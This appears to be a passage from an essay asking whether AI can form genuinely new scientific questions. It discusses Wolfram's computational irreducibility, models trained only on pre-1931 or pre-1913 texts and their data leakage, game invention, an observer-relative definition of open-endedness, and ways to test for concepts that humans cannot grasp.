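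The falling cost of solving stated problems is weak evidence about whether a model can form new questions. If a model has no chance of forming a particular question, cheaper attempts won't help. If its chance is one in a million per attempt, cutting the price of an attempt from $10 to 10 cents lowers the expected cost of forming the question from $10 million to $100,000. The cost of solving stated problems could fall in the same way in either case.

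### Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks no AI will ever "solve" science completely. His argument is about answers, and it is easiest to follow with an example he discovered, called Rule 30. The rule produces a growing pattern of black and white cells, row by row. The colour of each new cell depends on the three nearest cells in the row above. The new cell is black if the left one is black and the other two are white, or if the left one is white and at least one of the others is black. If we write 1 for black and 0 for white and start from a single black cell, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111.

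The middle cells of these rows are 1, 1, 0 and 1. One can find the millionth middle cell by calculating all the rows before it, and there may be no essentially faster way. Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls this computational irreducibility. He argues that a predictor, human or artificial, is also doing a computation, and that this computation can't be more sophisticated in kind than the one being predicted. The predictor therefore can't always predict the result without working through every step. He proposes this as a principle, but nobody has proved it in general.

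Wolfram tested the idea by training a small neural network on 32 million examples of a similar pattern. The network predicted the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. A larger network might do better. An AI with a computer could run the rule exactly, but it would have to go through all the steps.

If a question is irreducible, no better algorithm can remove the steps needed to answer it, so the cost of answering it falls only as fast as hardware improves. The question can still be easy to state. In 2019, for example, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether the middle column of rule 30 ever starts to repeat.

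Wolfram's own discoveries suggest that machines can find things to ask about. In 1981 he had a computer run every rule of a certain simple type, and one of them, rule 30, behaved in a more complicated way than he had expected of any of them. In 2000 a similar search found a single axiom for logic with six operations, when the simplest known before had nine. Wolfram chose what to search and recognised what was interesting, but he says he could never have constructed the axiom himself.

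Irreducibility also implies there will always be more to discover. It may limit how well anyone can choose questions, since sometimes the only way to find out whether a question is fruitful is to work on it.

### Models trained only on old texts

One could test whether AI can reach a new concept by training a model only on texts written before people had that concept. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests the same test for later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's abstract computer of 1936.

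A test of whether a model can make Einstein's leap to relativity would need training texts that end before 1907. That year, Einstein published the idea that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration, which is the leap Zahavy considers beyond language models. A model trained on physics up to 1911, the year Einstein calculated that gravity bends light, could have read the idea.

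Levine and his colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They don't report that it rediscovered anything. The closest result is from a programming test in which models trained on old text were given a few example programs and 100 tries at each problem. The only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that shifts every letter five places forward, one model wrote the reverse by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results on this test improve slowly as the models get larger.

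Later knowledge also leaked into the training data. This can happen when a document has the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues used a filter to remove such texts, but talkie can still give facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his laws. For a test on relativity, a single modern footnote about curved space might spoil the result.

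It is hard to prove that no later information has leaked into a model's training data. One method measures a model's "surprise" at descriptions of events, meaning how poorly it predicts the text, which should increase after the cut-off date. *A Language Model from 1913 (2026)* reports this increase in TypewriterLM, which was trained on texts from 1700 to 1913, but warns that it isn't enough to rule out leakage. *Lüshi-1840 (2026)*, on a model of classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840, gives a reason. Even for a model trained on the chronicle used in the test, surprise relative to a modern model was 9 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for earlier ones, which may be because the later chapters are harder to predict.

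Asking a model to recall later events is a better test, as long as it can recall earlier ones. If it cannot recall the French Revolution, its failure to recall the First World War proves little.

Cheaper substitutes exist, but they don't test the same thing. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past? (2026)* studies instructions that tell a modern model to answer as if its memory ended in a given year. The model has still learned about relativity, which can guide it towards the right idea even if it follows the instruction. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns known discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms. This makes the answer harder to recite, but whoever writes the puzzle has already identified the question.

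Success or failure by current historical models would be weak evidence, because a model could succeed thanks to later text leaking into its training data or fail for lack of good training data. A model trained on ordinary scans of old books learns only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Many of the relevant physics papers were also in German, while talkie was trained mostly on English text.

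The testers' hindsight is another problem. If they collect 1,000 ideas from a model and pick the one that resembles relativity, they have made the hardest choice themselves. The model should choose its best idea before anyone sees the list. It should also be able to get the result of any experiment that was possible at the time, without hints about which experiments turned out to matter.

### A game like Go, a conjecture like Riemann's

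Wolf suggests a higher standard, which is inventing a game as good as Go. Fortune (2025) reports that he sees this as the equivalent of asking a truly original question in science. It would impress him more than the way Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and Wolf considers it a brilliant answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go.

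In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented Yavalath, a board game that people play, in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses. Ludi recombined rules from existing games and tested the results by having the computer play against itself. Such tests show whether the first player wins too often or games drag on, and they could also show whether thinking further ahead keeps improving play. They can't predict whether people will enjoy the game for 2,000 years, as they have Go.

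A conjecture as fruitful as Riemann's would also take a long time to recognise. Computers could speed this up by measuring whether a new concept makes other problems easier. Suppose a solver tries to prove 1,000 known theorems with a new definition and again without it. At $1 per attempt, the comparison costs $2,000, and a definition that shortens many of the proofs is useful. But the test could miss good concepts whose uses take decades to find. Riemann extended the zeta function in 1859, and mathematicians did not use it to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out, until 1896.

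Wolf's standard is also too high to separate AI from people. Nearly every mathematician in history would fail to produce a conjecture as fruitful as Riemann's, so if an AI failed too, we would know only that it wasn't one of the greatest.

### Open-endedness depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general definition of endless discovery. It describes a system that produces a series of outputs, such as designs or theorems, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs.

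The outputs are novel if there is always a less predictable one further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

They are learnable if seeing more of them always makes later ones easier to predict:

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

A system is open-ended for an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. In this invented example, a physicist and a child watch the same system:

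| Average error in predicting | Output 30 | Output 40 | Output 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist, after 10 outputs | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Physicist, after 20 outputs | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Child, after 10 outputs | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Child, after 20 outputs | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The physicist and the child both find later outputs harder to predict, but only the physicist learns from the earlier ones. If the pattern continues, the system is open-ended for the physicist but not for the child.

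The definition rules out mere randomness. A television showing static soon stops being surprising, because the observer learns what static looks like. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the television stays surprising, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft finds nothing new in them. So a future AI might produce mathematics that is open-ended for other AIs but not for people. Hughes and colleagues warn that people could no longer give such a system informed guidance.

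The observer's memory also limits what they can learn. Someone who reads ever more advanced articles will eventually forget what a derivative is, and then can't follow an article that relies on it. A person with good notes can get further, and a profession that trains new members for a century can get further still. Whether humans can learn from an AI's output therefore depends on whether "humans" means one reader or a whole discipline. The same distinction matters for Deutsch's claim that people can in principle understand anything.

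Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness doesn't specify which discoveries matter. It lets the observer decide which errors count, so an observer who cares only about the length of a theorem could judge a stream of worthless theorems to be open-ended.

### What could count as evidence

Trying to teach people a new question that a machine has stated would show whether they can learn it. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in chess, using answers rather than questions. They extracted ideas from the program AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions. For a scientific question, researchers could check whether specialists who had studied it could explain it in their own words and ask useful follow-up questions.

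If people can't learn a question, any evidence that it exists has to be indirect. Hassabis has suggested that a superintelligence might think in 14 dimensions, according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. That wouldn't show that its questions are beyond people, because mathematicians already state and prove theorems about 14-dimensional spaces that none of them can picture. Unintelligible text from an AI wouldn't show it either, because the text could be nonsense.

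Successful predictions would at least show that an AI's work on such questions wasn't nonsense. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) distinguishes explaining a known result from predicting a new one. Einstein's theory explained the already-known drift in Mercury's orbit. It also predicted that the sun bends starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate suggests, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. RAND argues that if an AI predicted an important new phenomenon and a laboratory later confirmed it, one could hardly deny that the AI had some form of intelligence. RAND would find it much more conclusive evidence of understanding if the AI produced a new concept that people could grasp and build on, but an AI can't provide that evidence for a question people are unable to learn to understand.

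Suppose an AI publishes predictions for 20 experiments in advance, and each experiment has two possible outcomes that are equally likely under the best human theory. If all 20 predictions are right, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million.

But this would show only that the AI can predict something people can't. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than any person, and biologists had stated the question it answers long before. To find out whether a question or concept lies behind the predictions, researchers could ask the AI to write an explanation, then give that explanation both to human specialists and to a separate model that can't yet make the predictions. If the other model's predictions improve and the specialists' don't, even after years of study, the explanation contains something that people have failed to grasp,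 though they might still grasp it with more time or a better teacher.

The News International reports that Logan Wright of Yale, who has let Claude run laser experiments on a rubidium atom, expects AI will soon design an experiment humans can't understand. It is an open question whether the results would count as science, but they could still be useful if people can check the predictions.

In mathematics, a similar test could measure the cost of solving stated problems. Suppose an AI writes a library of definitions that Lean accepts but no mathematician understands. Testers could then give one model the same long list of open problems with and without the library. If the cost per solved problem fell from $10,000 to $500 with the library, its definitions would contain something valuable that people had not been able to state. The testers would need to check that the library didn't already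 include solutions to the problems. Mathematicians might still come to understand the definitions later.
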